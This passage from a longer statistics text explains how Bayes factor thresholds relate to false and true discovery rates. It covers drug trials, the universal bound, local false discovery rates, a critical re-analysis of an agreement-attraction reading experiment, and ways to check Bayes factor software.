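| 1 | 9.3% | 91% | 91% | 4.24 |
| 3.67 | 3.5% | 80% | 88% | 5.02 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 67% | 83% | 4.67 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 34% | 67% | 2.50 |

The TDR of 34% in the last row agrees with Jenkins's simulation. A threshold of 1 gives the right model most often, but 3.67 has the higher expected utility because false discoveries are much worse than misses. A threshold of 100 halves the expected utility. Better data would help far more than a lower threshold. Doubling the signal relative to the noise multiplies the mean of the logarithm by four, which raises the TDR at a threshold of 100 to 96%.

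### Bayes factors and p-values in drug trials

In a single test with a given sample size, p-values and Bayes factors can achieve the same combinations of false and true discovery rates, as they did in Witt's simulations. But drug regulators have often had to judge several trials together. The FDA approved the antidepressant citalopram under its traditional two-trial rule when two of five trials were significant.

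van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2019), in *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*, simulated sets of two, three or five trials. The effective drugs had an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and each trial had between 20 and 400 patients per group. The simulations compared the two-trial rule with meta-analysis and with a Bayes factor calculated from all the trials together, using thresholds of 3, 10 and 50. With five trials of 20 patients per group, a Bayes factor threshold of 50 approved slightly more effective drugs than the two-trial rule and slightly fewer ineffective ones. With 400 per group, there was no visible difference.

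The advantage comes mainly from pooling the data. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least two of five trials are significant in its favour is 0.6%. If it has an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and each group has 20 patients, that chance rises to 35%, using a normal approximation. A single test on the pooled data, using either a p-value or a Bayes factor with the cut-off set to give the same 0.6%, would approve the drug 62% of the time. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis also suggest this explanation, because the two-trial rule reduces each trial to a yes or no and discards the rest. In their simulations, meta-analysis approved more effective and more ineffective drugs than the other methods, as we would expect from pooling with a more lenient cut-off.

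In most of the comparisons, their false positive rate is not an FDR in the sense used here, because it also counts approvals of drugs whose effects are real but smaller than the minimum worthwhile effect, set at 0.15, 0.3 or 0.45 standard deviations. Most of the false positives were of this kind, so the rate fell when more of the simulated drugs had no effect at all, whereas an FDR does not depend on how common such drugs are.

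Large trials make trivial effects easy to detect. If five trials with 400 patients per group found an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the Bayes factor would be about 10, although the difference is below all three minimums. As a remedy, Betancourt describes widening the absence model to a "region of practical equivalence" that includes effects too small to matter. The researcher then declares a discovery only if the posterior probability of that region is low enough, and claims about negligible effects count as false discoveries in the FDR.

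## How much a declared discovery can be trusted

The FDR is the chance that a researcher claims an effect when there is none. Someone who reads a claim needs the reverse, the chance that there is no effect given that a researcher has claimed one. These two probabilities can differ greatly. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gives the example of a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population. The test is positive for 5% of people without the condition and 80% of people with it. Among 10,000 people, 495 of the 9,900 without the condition and 80 of the 100 with it would test positive. So 86% of positive results are wrong, even though only 5% of people without the condition test positive.

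### From two rates to one probability

The same count works for discoveries. A share P(H0) of studies look for an effect that does not exist, and a fraction FDR of those end in a claim. A share P(H1) look for an effect that does exist, and a fraction TDR of those end in a claim. Dividing the false claims by all the claims, and then dividing top and bottom by P(H0), gives:

probability that a claim is false = FDR / (FDR + O × TDR)

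The table applies this formula to the normal-mean example with 40 measurements, for two values of the prior odds. It also includes the threshold of 37 given by R/O when the odds are 1/10.

| Prior odds | Threshold | FDR | TDR | Probability that a claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 1.9% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 1/10 | 3.67 | 1.9% | 48% | 28% |
| 1/10 | 37 | 0.12% | 33% | 3.4% |

If a researcher moves from plausible to speculative hypotheses without changing the threshold, the share of declared discoveries that are false rises from 3.8% to 28%. Raising the threshold to 37 makes the discoveries reliable again, but the researcher then finds only a third of the real effects.

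A low FDR is little comfort if the TDR is just as low. Schad and colleagues report a design with an FDR of 3% and a TDR of 4%, for which the formula gives 43% at even prior odds. Colquhoun makes the same point about significance tests at the 5% level. If one candidate drug in ten works and the power is 80%, 36% of the positive results are false. If the power is only about 20%, the figure is 70%. (Colquhoun calls this probability the false discovery rate, as most statisticians would.)

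### A limit that needs only the threshold

The conversion formula requires both rates, which usually means running a simulation. If the Bayes factors are exact, the threshold alone gives a worst case. The FDR cannot exceed 1/k, because the TDR is at least k times as large. Dividing the top and bottom of the conversion formula by the FDR turns the same fact into a limit on false claims:

probability that a claim is false = 1 / (1 + O × TDR/FDR) ≤ 1 / (1 + kO)

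The threshold k that maximises expected utility is R/O, which makes the limit on the false discovery rate 1/(1 + R). For the harsher example utilities, this limit is 21%, whether the prior odds are even or one in a million. A researcher who declares a discovery only when H1 is at least 79% probable is wrong at most 21% of the time on average. Keeping the even-odds threshold of 3.67 when the prior odds are 1/10 raises the limit to 73%.

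The study design affects how close the claims come to the limit. At even prior odds and a threshold of 3.67, the probability that a claim is false is 13% with four measurements, 3.8% with 40 and 0.9% with 400. It is higher in very small studies because most of the results that pass the threshold only just pass it.

*The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (Sanborn and Hills) traces the limit of 1/k to Smith (1953), Birnbaum (1962), Kerridge (1963) and Robbins (1970). Richard Royall later named it the universal bound. Kerridge's version concerns posterior probabilities, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves it for any prior odds. Under this law, the chance that the posterior probability of a true hypothesis falls to p or below is at most p/(1 − p) times the prior odds in favour of its rivals. If H0 is true, the prior odds are even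 and p is 21.4%, the limit is 27%, which is again 1/3.67.

The bound does not depend on when the researcher stops collecting data, because the argument for it also works if the data sets differ in size. The false positive rate of a significance test does depend on this. Sanborn and Hills reproduce a calculation in which a researcher tests at the 5% level after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result. When there is no effect, the researcher still gets a significant result 19% of the time with ten batches and 32% with 50, and is certain to get one with unlimited data. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Royall's remark that an unscrupulous researcher who tries the same with likelihood ratios will probably be "eternally frustrated".

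However, stopping at the threshold makes the average claim more likely to be false. Suppose a researcher checks the Bayes factor after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches 3.67. If each observation changes the Bayes factor only slightly, every claim has a Bayes factor just above 3.67. With unlimited data, the researcher would eventually find every real effect, but would also declare a discovery in about 27% of the studies without one. At even prior odds, about 21% of the claims would be false, which is the upper limit.

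With a fixed sample size, the bound of 1/k on the FDR is very loose. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a tighter bound for large samples when H1 specifies a single effect. If the z-score has a mean of d under H1, the Bayes factor is exp(dz − d²/2), which reaches k when z is d/2 + (ln k)/d. This cut-off is at least √(2 ln k) for any d, so the FDR is at most Φ(−√(2 ln k)). The tighter bound is 5.3% for a threshold of 3.67 and 1.6% for a threshold of 10, compared with 27% and 10% from the 1/k bound.

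Sanborn and Hills stress that the universal bound requires one of the hypotheses to be true and the true one to have no free parameters. An H0 that fixes every parameter meets the second condition. For any other H0, the bound applies only to the FDR averaged over the prior (*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, 2024).

Claims that there is no effect are more open to error, because H1 covers effects of every size. For example, with 400 measurements and a true mean of 0.05σ, the Bayes factor favours H0 by at least three to one in 71% of studies, although the bound would imply at most a third. A researcher can therefore rely on the bound for a claimed discovery, but not for a claim that a small effect is absent.

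### The average claim and the claim in hand

In the example with 40 measurements and even prior odds, 3.8% of claims are false. But a result that only just reaches the threshold has a Bayes factor of 3.67, so its own chance of being false is 1/4.67, or 21%. For any single result, the probability is:

probability that this claim is false = 1 / (1 + BF10 × O)

| z-score | Bayes factor | Probability that this claim is false |
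|---|---|---|
| 2.34 | 3.67 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 16% |
| 3 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 434 | 0.2% |

The 3.8% is the average of these individual probabilities over all claims, and it describes few of them well. About 30% of claims have z-scores below 3.12, where the individual probability equals the average. Of these weaker claims, 11% are false, compared with 0.5% of the stronger ones, so the weaker claims account for about nine-tenths of all false claims.

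The local false discovery rate is the probability that a particular discovery is false. In one simulation in *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025), 150 of 3,000 tests have a real effect, which raises their average z-score to 2. Tests without an effect produce 14% of the results with a z-score of 3 or more, but 26% of those with a z-score of exactly 3. Xiang and colleagues warn that people who use an average like the 14% to judge a single finding will be systematically over-optimistic.

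They also show that if a false positive loses λ times as much utility as a miss, the best rule is to reject when the local rate is at most 1/(1 + λ). When λ equals R, this rule is equivalent to the threshold R/O. A researcher with the harsher utilities should therefore make claims that have up to a 21% chance of being false, though the average chance across their claims will usually be much lower. Setting the threshold so that the average is 21% would be a mistake, because the weakest claims would then lose more utility than they gain.

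The average is the right figure for an editor choosing a policy, or for a reader who knows only that somebody declared a discovery at a given threshold. A reader who knows the Bayes factor should use that instead. Once we know that it is 5.2, we learn nothing more from the fact that it exceeded 3.67, and the values of 18 or 434 that the study might have produced are irrelevant. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) likewise uses the probabilities of misleading evidence only to plan experiments, and the likelihood ratio to describe the evidence afterwards.

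Bates and colleagues note that their guarantee for drug regulators holds on average, and leave open whether a similar one exists for a single observed result. A regulator could therefore keep false approvals below the limit overall and still have little assurance about a drug that barely passed.

The observed Bayes factor is the better guide only if it is accurate. For example, if software doubled every Bayes factor, a claim with a reported value of 3.67 would have a 35% chance of being false at even prior odds, not the 21% implied by the reported value.

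### Before and after the experiment

In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend that researchers report the pre-experimental rejection ratio with the design and the post-experimental rejection ratio with the results. The pre-experimental ratio is the power divided by the significance level, or TDR/FDR. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the odds that a declared discovery will be true. The post-experimental ratio is the Bayes factor. In the normal-mean example, the pre-experimental ratio is 25 to 1, while the post-experimental ratio for a result at the threshold is 3.67 to 1.

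The main example is a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. Infections occurred in 74 of 8,198 people given a placebo and 51 of 8,197 given the vaccine, which gives a z-score of 2.06 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The trial had 45% power at the 5% level, so the pre-experimental ratio of power to significance level was 9 to 1. The Bayes factor was 4.0 under a prior based on the study team's own planning. It rose to 5.6 under the most favourable prior that did not make large effects more probable than small ones, and no prior could raise it above 8.4. At even prior odds, the team's prior therefore gives a 20% probability that the vaccine did not work, twice the 10% implied by the pre-experimental ratio. Misreading the p-value as odds of 50 to 1 would give 2%.

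Results in genetics range more widely. In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium looked for links between genes and diseases, with prior odds of about 1 in 100,000 for each candidate. Its researchers wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a claim was true and assumed a power of 50%, so they chose a significance level of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Other studies have replicated virtually all of the 21 associations they reported. But the posterior odds for the individual associations ranged from 1/10 to 10⁶⁸. The claim with the lowest odds was 91% likely to be false, although the average for the policy was 9%. A threshold for the Bayes factor itself would have excluded that claim for anyone whose R is above 1/10.

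Bayarri and colleagues also connect the two ratios mathematically. If D is the set of all data sets that lead to a claim, the average Bayes factor among false discoveries equals the pre-experimental ratio:

∫_D BF10 × p(y | H0) dy / FDR = ∫_D p(y | H1) dy / FDR = TDR / FDR

Bayarri and colleagues take this as a frequentist justification for reporting Bayes factors, since the reported ratios average out to the true one over many studies. Rare, very large values raise that average, which weakens the justification. In the normal-mean example, the average Bayes factor among false discoveries is 25, but half of them have a Bayes factor below 6.4. Reporting 25 to 1 after every claim would also average out to the true ratio. Bayarri and colleagues call that the worst of the valid reports because it ignores how strong the data are. The Bayes factor does reflect the strength of the data, which is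 a better argument for reporting it.

### Results close to p = 0.05

Colquhoun applied the same distinction to p-values. He simulated 100,000 studies with a real difference of one standard deviation between two groups of 16, and another 100,000 with no difference. At even prior odds, 6% of all results with p-values of 0.05 or less were false. Of the results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05, 1,424 came from studies with a real difference and 511 from studies without one, so 26% were false. If only a tenth of the studies had a real difference, that figure would be 76%.

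According to the paper's abstract, anyone who uses p = 0.05 to claim a discovery "will be wrong at least 30% of the time". The body of the paper makes clear that this figure applies to results with p-values close to 0.05, not to all significant results.

The figure of 30% comes from a formula that James Berger and others developed for the largest Bayes factor a p-value can represent:

BF10 ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

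For a p-value of 0.05, this maximum Bayes factor is 2.46, which at even prior odds means at least a 29% chance that the claim is false. Colquhoun describes the formula as valid for a prior of any shape, but his own simulation gave a 26% chance, from a Bayes factor of 1,424/511, or 2.8, which is above the supposed maximum. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues state a condition for the formula on how p-values behave when the effect is real. An H1 that specifies a single effect size, as in Colquhoun's simulation, need not meet that condition.

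The exception is small, so the formula is still useful for reading papers that report only p-values. With the harsher utilities and even prior odds, a p-value above about 0.028 cannot justify a claim, because the Bayes factor cannot reach the required 3.67. At prior odds of 1/10, the limit is about 0.0016. Colquhoun recommends claiming a discovery only when the p-value is 0.001 or less. At a p-value of 0.001, the minimum risk of a false discovery is 1.8% with even prior odds and 16% with prior odds of 1/10.

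### Reading a simulated rate of zero

If the FDR were entered as zero, the conversion formula would give every claim a 100% probability of being true, however implausible the effect. The simulation by Schad and colleagues produced no false discoveries at a threshold of 10, but this supports only an upper limit of about 1.2% on the FDR. If the FDR is x, the chance of seeing no false discoveries in 245 data sets without an effect is (1 − x)²⁴⁵, which falls to 5% when x is about 1.2%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of data sets, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 data sets without an effect. With the simulated TDR of 48%, an FDR of 1.2% would make about 2.5% of claims false at even prior odds and 20% at prior odds of 1/10. Under the z-score model of this experiment, the FDR is 0.5%, and at that rate a simulation of this size would produce no false discoveries 29%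 of the time.

A second identity from Bayarri and colleagues allows a much more precise estimate from the same simulation. Among true discoveries, the average of 1/BF10 equals FDR/TDR. The researcher can therefore estimate the FDR from the data sets that have an effect, by adding up 1/BF10 for those that pass the threshold and dividing by the total number of data sets with an effect. In the z-score model, 253 such data sets would give an FDR of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. This method assumes the Bayes factors are correct, so a researcher who doubts them still has to count false discoveries.

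## A worked case: a discovery claim from reading times

Schad and colleagues apply the whole method to a real reading experiment. The Bayes factor is about 6.5, which exceeds the threshold from their simulation, so they declare a discovery. They then calculate a 43% chance that the claim is false, which is hard to reconcile with accurate Bayes factors.

### The experiment

The sentence "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen" is ungrammatical, because the verb is plural and its subject, "key", is singular. "The key to the cabinet are in the kitchen" contains the same mistake, but readers tend to spend longer on its verb. Linguists call this difference agreement attraction. One explanation is that the first sentence seems grammatical because the plural noun "cabinets" appears to agree with the nearby verb. In one computational model of reading, the effect arises from the way people retrieve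 earlier words from memory.

The data come from the first experiment in a 2015 article by Lago and colleagues on agreement in Spanish. The 32 participants read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word, and the time they spent on each word was recorded. H0 is that whether the nearby noun is singular or plural does not affect the average reading time at the verb, and H1 is that it does.

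### The prior and the Bayes factor

For H1, Schad and colleagues took their prior from a meta-analysis by Jäger, Engelmann and Vasishth (2017). It estimated that people read the verb 22 milliseconds faster after a plural noun, with a 95% interval from 9 to 36. The statistical model uses the logarithm of the reading time and codes the two conditions as −1 and +1. For a typical reading time of e⁶, or 403 milliseconds, the effect β on this scale is the solution of:

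e^(6 + β) − e^(6 − β) = −22, which gives β ≈ −0.027

Schad and colleagues rounded this to a prior mean of −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.009. They therefore expected a difference of about 24 milliseconds, give or take 7.

The estimate of β was −0.031, or about 25 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to −0.015. This interval excludes zero, but so does the prior's 95% interval, from −0.048 to −0.012. Schad and colleagues warn against treating such an interval as evidence that an effect exists. The Bayes factor, which does compare the hypotheses of an effect and no effect, was between 6.39 and 6.60 in four separate computations. At even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 6.5 means an 87% probability that the effect is real.

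A normal approximation helps to show where this number comes from. Let b be the estimate from the data alone and s its standard error, and let m and τ be the mean and standard deviation of the prior. Then:

BF10 = s / √(s² + τ²) × exp[b² / (2s²) − (b − m)² / (2(s² + τ²))]

An estimate of −0.035 with a standard error of 0.0175 (28 ± 14 milliseconds) gives a Bayes factor of 6.4 and roughly the same fitted β as the full model. On the data alone, the effect is therefore about two standard errors from zero. The rest of the support for H1 comes from how closely the prior matched the size and direction of the effect.

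Schad and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the prior. The meta-analysis already included the data from Lago and colleagues, so the analysis uses those data twice. Most studies in the meta-analysis were also too small to detect the effect reliably, and small studies are easier to publish when they overestimate an effect, so 22 milliseconds may be too high.

Schad and colleagues also tried ten priors with a mean of zero, which favour neither direction. The Bayes factor was highest, but still below 3, with a prior standard deviation of 0.03. Under the normal approximation, this maximum is 2.2, at the same standard deviation. With the harsher utilities and even prior odds, the threshold is 3.67, so a researcher without the meta-analysis should not declare a discovery.

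### The first simulation

To choose a threshold, Schad and colleagues simulated 500 data sets with the same design, using even prior odds and the harsher utilities. A threshold of 5 had the highest average utility. The observed Bayes factor of 6.5 was above this threshold, so they declared that agreement attraction exists.

At that threshold, the simulation had an FDR of 3% and a TDR of only 4%. Schad and colleagues calculated the 43% chance that a claim is false as 3/(3 + 4). They concluded that, with such vague priors, the design was inadequate for making a decision.

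The priors for the noise were the vague ones. In half of the simulated experiments, the effect varied between readers with a standard deviation of more than 0.34, over ten times the average effect. At that value, a reader one standard deviation from the average spends about twice as long on the verb in one condition as in the other. With 32 readers, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.06, twice the effect that the experiment is meant to detect. In the real data, the standard deviation between readers was only about 0.03.

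Most simulated experiments could therefore provide very little evidence about whether the effect was real. The prior probability of H1 was 50%, and the average posterior probability was 54% when the effect was real and 46% when it was absent.

### Testing the 43%

A weak design explains the low TDR, but not why the FDR is nearly as high. With exact Bayes factors and a threshold of 5, the TDR must be at least five times the FDR, however noisy the experiment, so an FDR of 3% requires a TDR of at least 15%. At even prior odds, at most one in six claims (17%) should be false, and a claim with the observed Bayes factor of 6.5 has a 1/7.5 (13%) chance of being false.

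The reported rates also conflict with the choice of threshold. With the harsher utilities and even prior odds, they give an expected utility of:

7.5 × 0.04 − 27.5 × 0.03 ≈ −0.5

Never declaring a discovery gives 0. A threshold above every Bayes factor in the simulation would therefore have done better than 5.

Both problems remain after allowing for rounding. The most favourable rates that round to 3% and 4% are 2.5% and 4.5%, which would still make 36% of claims false and give an expected utility of −0.35.

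The rates are unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 data sets under each hypothesis, an FDR of 3% means seven or eight false discoveries, and a TDR of 4% means nine to eleven true ones. If every claim had a one-in-six chance of being false, the highest that exact Bayes factors allow, eight or more of 18 claims would be false in about 0.5% of simulations, and seven or more in about 2%. The actual probabilities are lower because most Bayes factors that pass the threshold are above 5.

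### What could have gone wrong

Large random errors in the estimated Bayes factors would explain why the two rates are so close. At a standard error of 0.06, an exact Bayes factor would exceed 5 in fewer than one in 300 data sets, even when the effect is real. Such errors would push some uninformative data sets past the threshold, about equally often under H0 and H1.

The posterior probabilities partly support this explanation. Schad and colleagues report that some data sets gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, although the distributions looked much the same under both hypotheses. They call this support an illusion and attribute it to the design. But with exact Bayes factors, a noisy design should usually leave the probability of H1 near 50%, and data sets that raise it to 95% should come from H1 19 times out of 20.

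Schad and colleagues checked the Bayes factors by comparing the average posterior probability of H1 across all 500 data sets, which was 50.3%, with the prior probability of 50%. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, show that this check misses many problems. They also found that the bridge sampling software passed every check on the models they tested, which is a reason to doubt that the errors were large.

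Neither chance nor estimation error explains why 5 came out as the best threshold. The simulation scores every threshold against the known truth, so never declaring a discovery should have scored higher than a threshold with negative utility. The search may have covered only a limited range of thresholds. If most of the false discoveries had Bayes factors above that range, 5 could have been the best value tried. But a limited range would not explain why the FDR was so close to the TDR, so more than one thing probably went wrong. Alternatively, the manuscript may report the rates for a different threshold by mistake.

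Schad and colleagues have put their code online, so other researchers could recompute the Bayes factors for the 16 to 19 data sets that passed the threshold, using more iterations. If the values changed substantially, estimation error would be the likely cause. Researchers could also extend the range of thresholds and repeat the simulation with new random numbers. Until someone runs these checks, 43% is not a reliable estimate of the risk that the claim is false.

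### A second simulation with realistic noise

Schad and colleagues then repeated the simulation with narrower priors, taken from the model fitted to the data from Lago and colleagues. The best threshold was 4, with an FDR of 5% and a TDR of 45%. The same calculation as before gives a 10% chance that a discovery claim is false. The Bayes factor for the real data barely changed, at 6.7, and was above the threshold, so they again declared a discovery.

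These rates are consistent with accurate Bayes factors. The TDR is nine times the FDR, well above the minimum of four, and the expected utility is 2.0. With the same standard error as before and the new prior for the effect, the normal approximation gives an FDR of 4% and a TDR of 47%.

Schad and colleagues stress that researchers should not normally choose priors this way. The analysis used the same reading times three times, in the meta-analysis, the new priors and the Bayes factor. However, the prior for the effect hardly changed. The TDR rose mainly because the simulated noise was now realistic, and a researcher could have estimated that noise from other reading experiments.

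The normal approximation also shows how much a larger study would help. The table uses the original prior for the effect, a threshold of 3.67, even prior odds and the harsher utilities. Its values are calculated with a standard error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readers.

| Readers | FDR | TDR | Expected utility | Probability that a claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
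| 32 | 4.6% | 51% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 64 | 3.5% | 69% | 4.2 | 5% |
| 128 | 2.0% | 83% | 5.7 | 2% |

These figures depend on the meta-analysis being right about the size of the effect. If the true difference were 12 milliseconds instead of 24, a study with 32 readers would detect it only about 20% of the time.

### Repeating the experiment

A TDR near one half means that repeating the experiment could easily reverse the decision. Schad and colleagues simulated 50 replications from the fitted model, all with a real effect. The Bayes factors ranged from below 1/3 (moderate evidence for H0) to above 10 (strong evidence for H1). Under the normal approximation, about half of such replications would pass a threshold of 3.67. The 95% intervals for the effect excluded zero in every replication, mainly because the prior did.

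Replications simulated from a study with 181 participants had Bayes factors between 1.3 and 1.7. Schad and colleagues take this as a sign that large samples make Bayes factors stable, but add that the simulated data sets may have been very similar. The second explanation is more convincing, because in a real replication the estimate typically moves by about one standard error, however large the sample. With the wide prior used for this study, an increase of one standard error would multiply a Bayes factor of 1.5 by more than ten. A larger study makes the decision more reliable because the typical Bayes factor is further from the threshold, not because the Bayes factor varies less.

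Schad and colleagues also compared ten real data sets on agreement attraction, including the one from Lago and colleagues. The experiments differed in language, sentence structure and method, and some measured eye movements. With priors that had a mean of zero, only one of the ten data sets gave a Bayes factor above 3, and none gave strong evidence for the effect. With the widest prior, which allowed for very large effects, nine of the ten favoured H0 by at least three to one.

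However, all ten estimates pointed in the expected direction, which would happen only once in 1,024 times if there were no effect. Schad and colleagues combined the estimates in a meta-analysis that allowed the effect to differ between studies, and the Bayes factor rose above 100.

Ten inconclusive studies can add up to strong evidence because they all estimate the same effect. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.0175 and an estimate 1.2 standard errors from zero, and the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. Each study alone gives a Bayes factor of 0.86, slightly in favour of H0. Pooling them puts the estimate 3.8 standard errors from zero and gives a Bayes factor of about 190. Multiplying the ten separate Bayes factors would give about 0.2, which is wrong because it reuses the original prior for each study, ignoring what the earlier studies showed about the size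 of the effect.

Pooling works only if the inconclusive studies are available. Suppose the true difference averages 24 milliseconds, as in the prior, but laboratories test 32 readers per study and publish only the studies that pass the threshold of 3.67. The average published estimate would be about 37 milliseconds, and a meta-analysis of those studies would have the same bias. A threshold for declaring discoveries should therefore not determine which studies get published.

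## When the Bayes factor is miscalculated or its priors are wrong

The threshold R/O is right only if the Bayes factor is calculated correctly and its prior matches the effects researchers study. If either condition fails, discoveries declared at that threshold may be false more often than expected.

### How bridge sampling works

Few realistic models have a marginal likelihood that can be calculated exactly. Bayesian software instead draws parameter values at random from the posterior distribution, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, p(y | θ) p(θ). The marginal likelihood is the total area under the curve p(y | θ) p(θ), and the draws show where this curve is high but not how large the area is.

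Bridge sampling finds the area by comparing the curve with another whose area is known. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Split the posterior draws into two sets and fit a normal distribution, q, to the first set.
2. Draw new parameter values from q.
3. Calculate the heights of both curves at the new values and at the second set of posterior draws.
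4. Estimate the marginal likelihood as a ratio of two averages:

p(y) = average of p(y | θ) p(θ) h(θ) over draws from q / average of q(θ) h(θ) over posterior draws

Here h is a weighting function. The formula holds for almost any h, because the upper average estimates an integral and the lower average estimates the same integral divided by p(y). The best h limits how much a single draw can contribute. This h depends on p(y), so the software starts with a guess for p(y) and repeats the fourth step until the estimate stops changing.

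The method works well when the two curves overlap. Micaletto and Vehtari point out that when the overlap is poor, most terms can be so small that a few draws dominate the estimate. In one of their test models, the logarithm of the estimate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.8, so typical errors exceeded a factor of 100. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it states that a few extreme draws cannot dominate the estimate because each term has an upper limit.

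Their formula for the standard error gave only about 1.0 for that model. The formula cannot give more than about 1.05, however bad the estimate is, so a value near 1 is a sign of failure. They found the formula trustworthy when it gave values below 0.3, but an error of that size can still matter for a decision. If both log marginal likelihoods have a standard error of 0.3, two standard errors for the Bayes factor amount to a factor of 2.3. When the reported Bayes factor is 6.5, the true value could then be anything from 2.8 to 15, a range that includes a threshold of 3.67.

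### Unstable estimates and biased estimates

A researcher can detect an unstable estimate by repeating the analysis on the same data with new random draws and checking whether the result changes. This check can miss a biased estimate, which may barely change between runs but settles on the wrong value. More draws reduce instability, but they do not correct a mistake in the model or the code.

Schad and colleagues measured how much Bayes factor estimates vary by analysing one simulated data set 100 times. Bridge sampling gave fairly stable estimates with 10,000 iterations and less stable ones with 2,000, the default in their software. The Savage–Dickey method, which divides the prior density at an effect of zero by the posterior density there, was much less stable. The effect in this data set was far from zero, so hardly any posterior draws fell near zero. When Schad and colleagues removed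 the effect, the method became stable.

Bridge sampling also failed outright on one simulated data set, returning a Bayes factor of −3 × 10⁻⁸⁶. This error was easy to spot because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. In other cases, the software may issue a warning. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) tested common experimental designs and found that the estimates were accurate when there was no warning, but sometimes biased and variable when there was one.

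Software can't warn about every mistake in a model's code. Modrák and colleagues cite a survey in which nine of 21 models with truncated distributions left out a normalising constant. For example, a normal prior centred at zero and restricted to positive values needs twice its usual density to keep its total probability at one. If H1 has such a prior and H0 does not, forgetting the doubling halves every Bayes factor, and rerunning the analysis repeats the error.

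### Checking the average posterior probability

Researchers can look for bias with the same kind of simulation that they use to choose a threshold. The simplest check is to convert each simulated Bayes factor to a posterior probability of H1 and average the results. The average should equal the prior probability of H1, because a researcher who expected the data to raise that probability on average should have started with a higher prior.

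In the reaction-time experiment, Schad and colleagues found an average of 49.9% after 500 simulations, with a 95% interval from 45.5% to 54.3%. Under the z-score model of that experiment, doubling every Bayes factor would raise the average to about 61%, well above that interval, so a fault of that kind is very unlikely.

Schad and colleagues then analysed the same design with models that ignored how much the effect varied from person to person. The average probability of H1 rose to 58.6%. When there was no effect, it was 34% instead of 27%, because the models wrongly counted differences between people as evidence of a general effect.

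An analysis can pass this check and still be useless. At even prior odds, a program that ignores the data and always returns a Bayes factor of 1 gives a posterior probability of 50% every time, so the average is exactly right.

A harmful program can pass too. Modrák and colleagues use an example with a single yes-or-no observation, where "yes" has a probability of 80% under H1 and 20% under H0. At even prior odds, the correct probability of H1 is 80% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no". A program that swaps the two hypotheses reports 20% and 80% instead. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely overall, so the average reported probability is still 50%. With the harsher utilities and a threshold of 3.67, the correct program has an expected utility of 0.5 and the faulty one has −20.5.

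### Good's check

I. J. Good suggested another check, based on a result he credited to Alan Turing: the average Bayes factor in favour of the false hypothesis is 1. If H1 is true, for example, the average of p(y | H0) / p(y | H1) over all possible data sets is:

Σ [p(y | H0) / p(y | H1)] × p(y | H1) = Σ p(y | H0) = 1

Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024), in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, illustrate this with two coin tosses. H0 is a fair coin, and H1 treats every probability of heads as equally likely. Under H1, zero, one and two heads each have probability 1/3. Under H0, their probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The Bayes factors in favour of H0 are therefore 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4, and their average under H1 is 1.

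The Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1, the value for no evidence, because a few large values balance many small ones. This also makes the check difficult to use. When Sekulovski and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin, the average Bayes factor for H1 seemed to settle on the wrong value because the rarest and largest values had not occurred.

In the normal-mean example with 40 measurements, the Bayes factor for H1 has infinite variance when H0 is true, so the margin of error for its average is never reliable. The check is much easier in the other direction because the Bayes factor for H0 cannot exceed 3.3, and its average over 140 data sets simulated under H1 has a standard error of 0.1. Sekulovski and colleagues also found that the check works better when the simulated data come from the more flexible hypothesis.

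Okada (2026) solves the variance problem with square roots in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*. If the Bayes factors are correct, the average of √BF10 under H0 should equal the average of 1/√BF10 under H1, and neither square root can have a variance above 1. In the normal-mean example, both averages should be 0.74. If software doubled every Bayes factor, the averages would be 1.05 under H0 and 0.53 under H1.

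These checks also miss some errors. A program that always returns a Bayes factor of 1 passes both. Good's original check detects the program that confuses the hypotheses, because its average is 3.25 instead of 1. But in Okada's version, that program gives 1.7 for both averages. Since they agree, only a researcher who knew that a correct average cannot exceed 1 would notice the fault.

### Checking probabilities as forecasts

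Modrák and colleagues test posterior probabilities as one would test a weather forecaster's chances of rain. Among simulated data sets for which the software reports an 80% probability of H1, H1 should be true in about 80%. This test detects the program that swaps the two hypotheses, because H1 is true in only 20% of the cases where it reports 80%.

*B-B plot* (2026) proposes a similar check for Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5, for example, should occur five times as often under H1 as under H0. Plotting the ratio of these frequencies against the reported Bayes factor should give a diagonal line.

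A program that ignores the data and always reports 50% still passes the forecast test, because H1 is true half the time. To detect this fault, Modrák and colleagues use a fuller form of simulation-based calibration (SBC). Schad and colleagues call the check on the average SBC, but Modrák and colleagues regard it as a different and weaker method.

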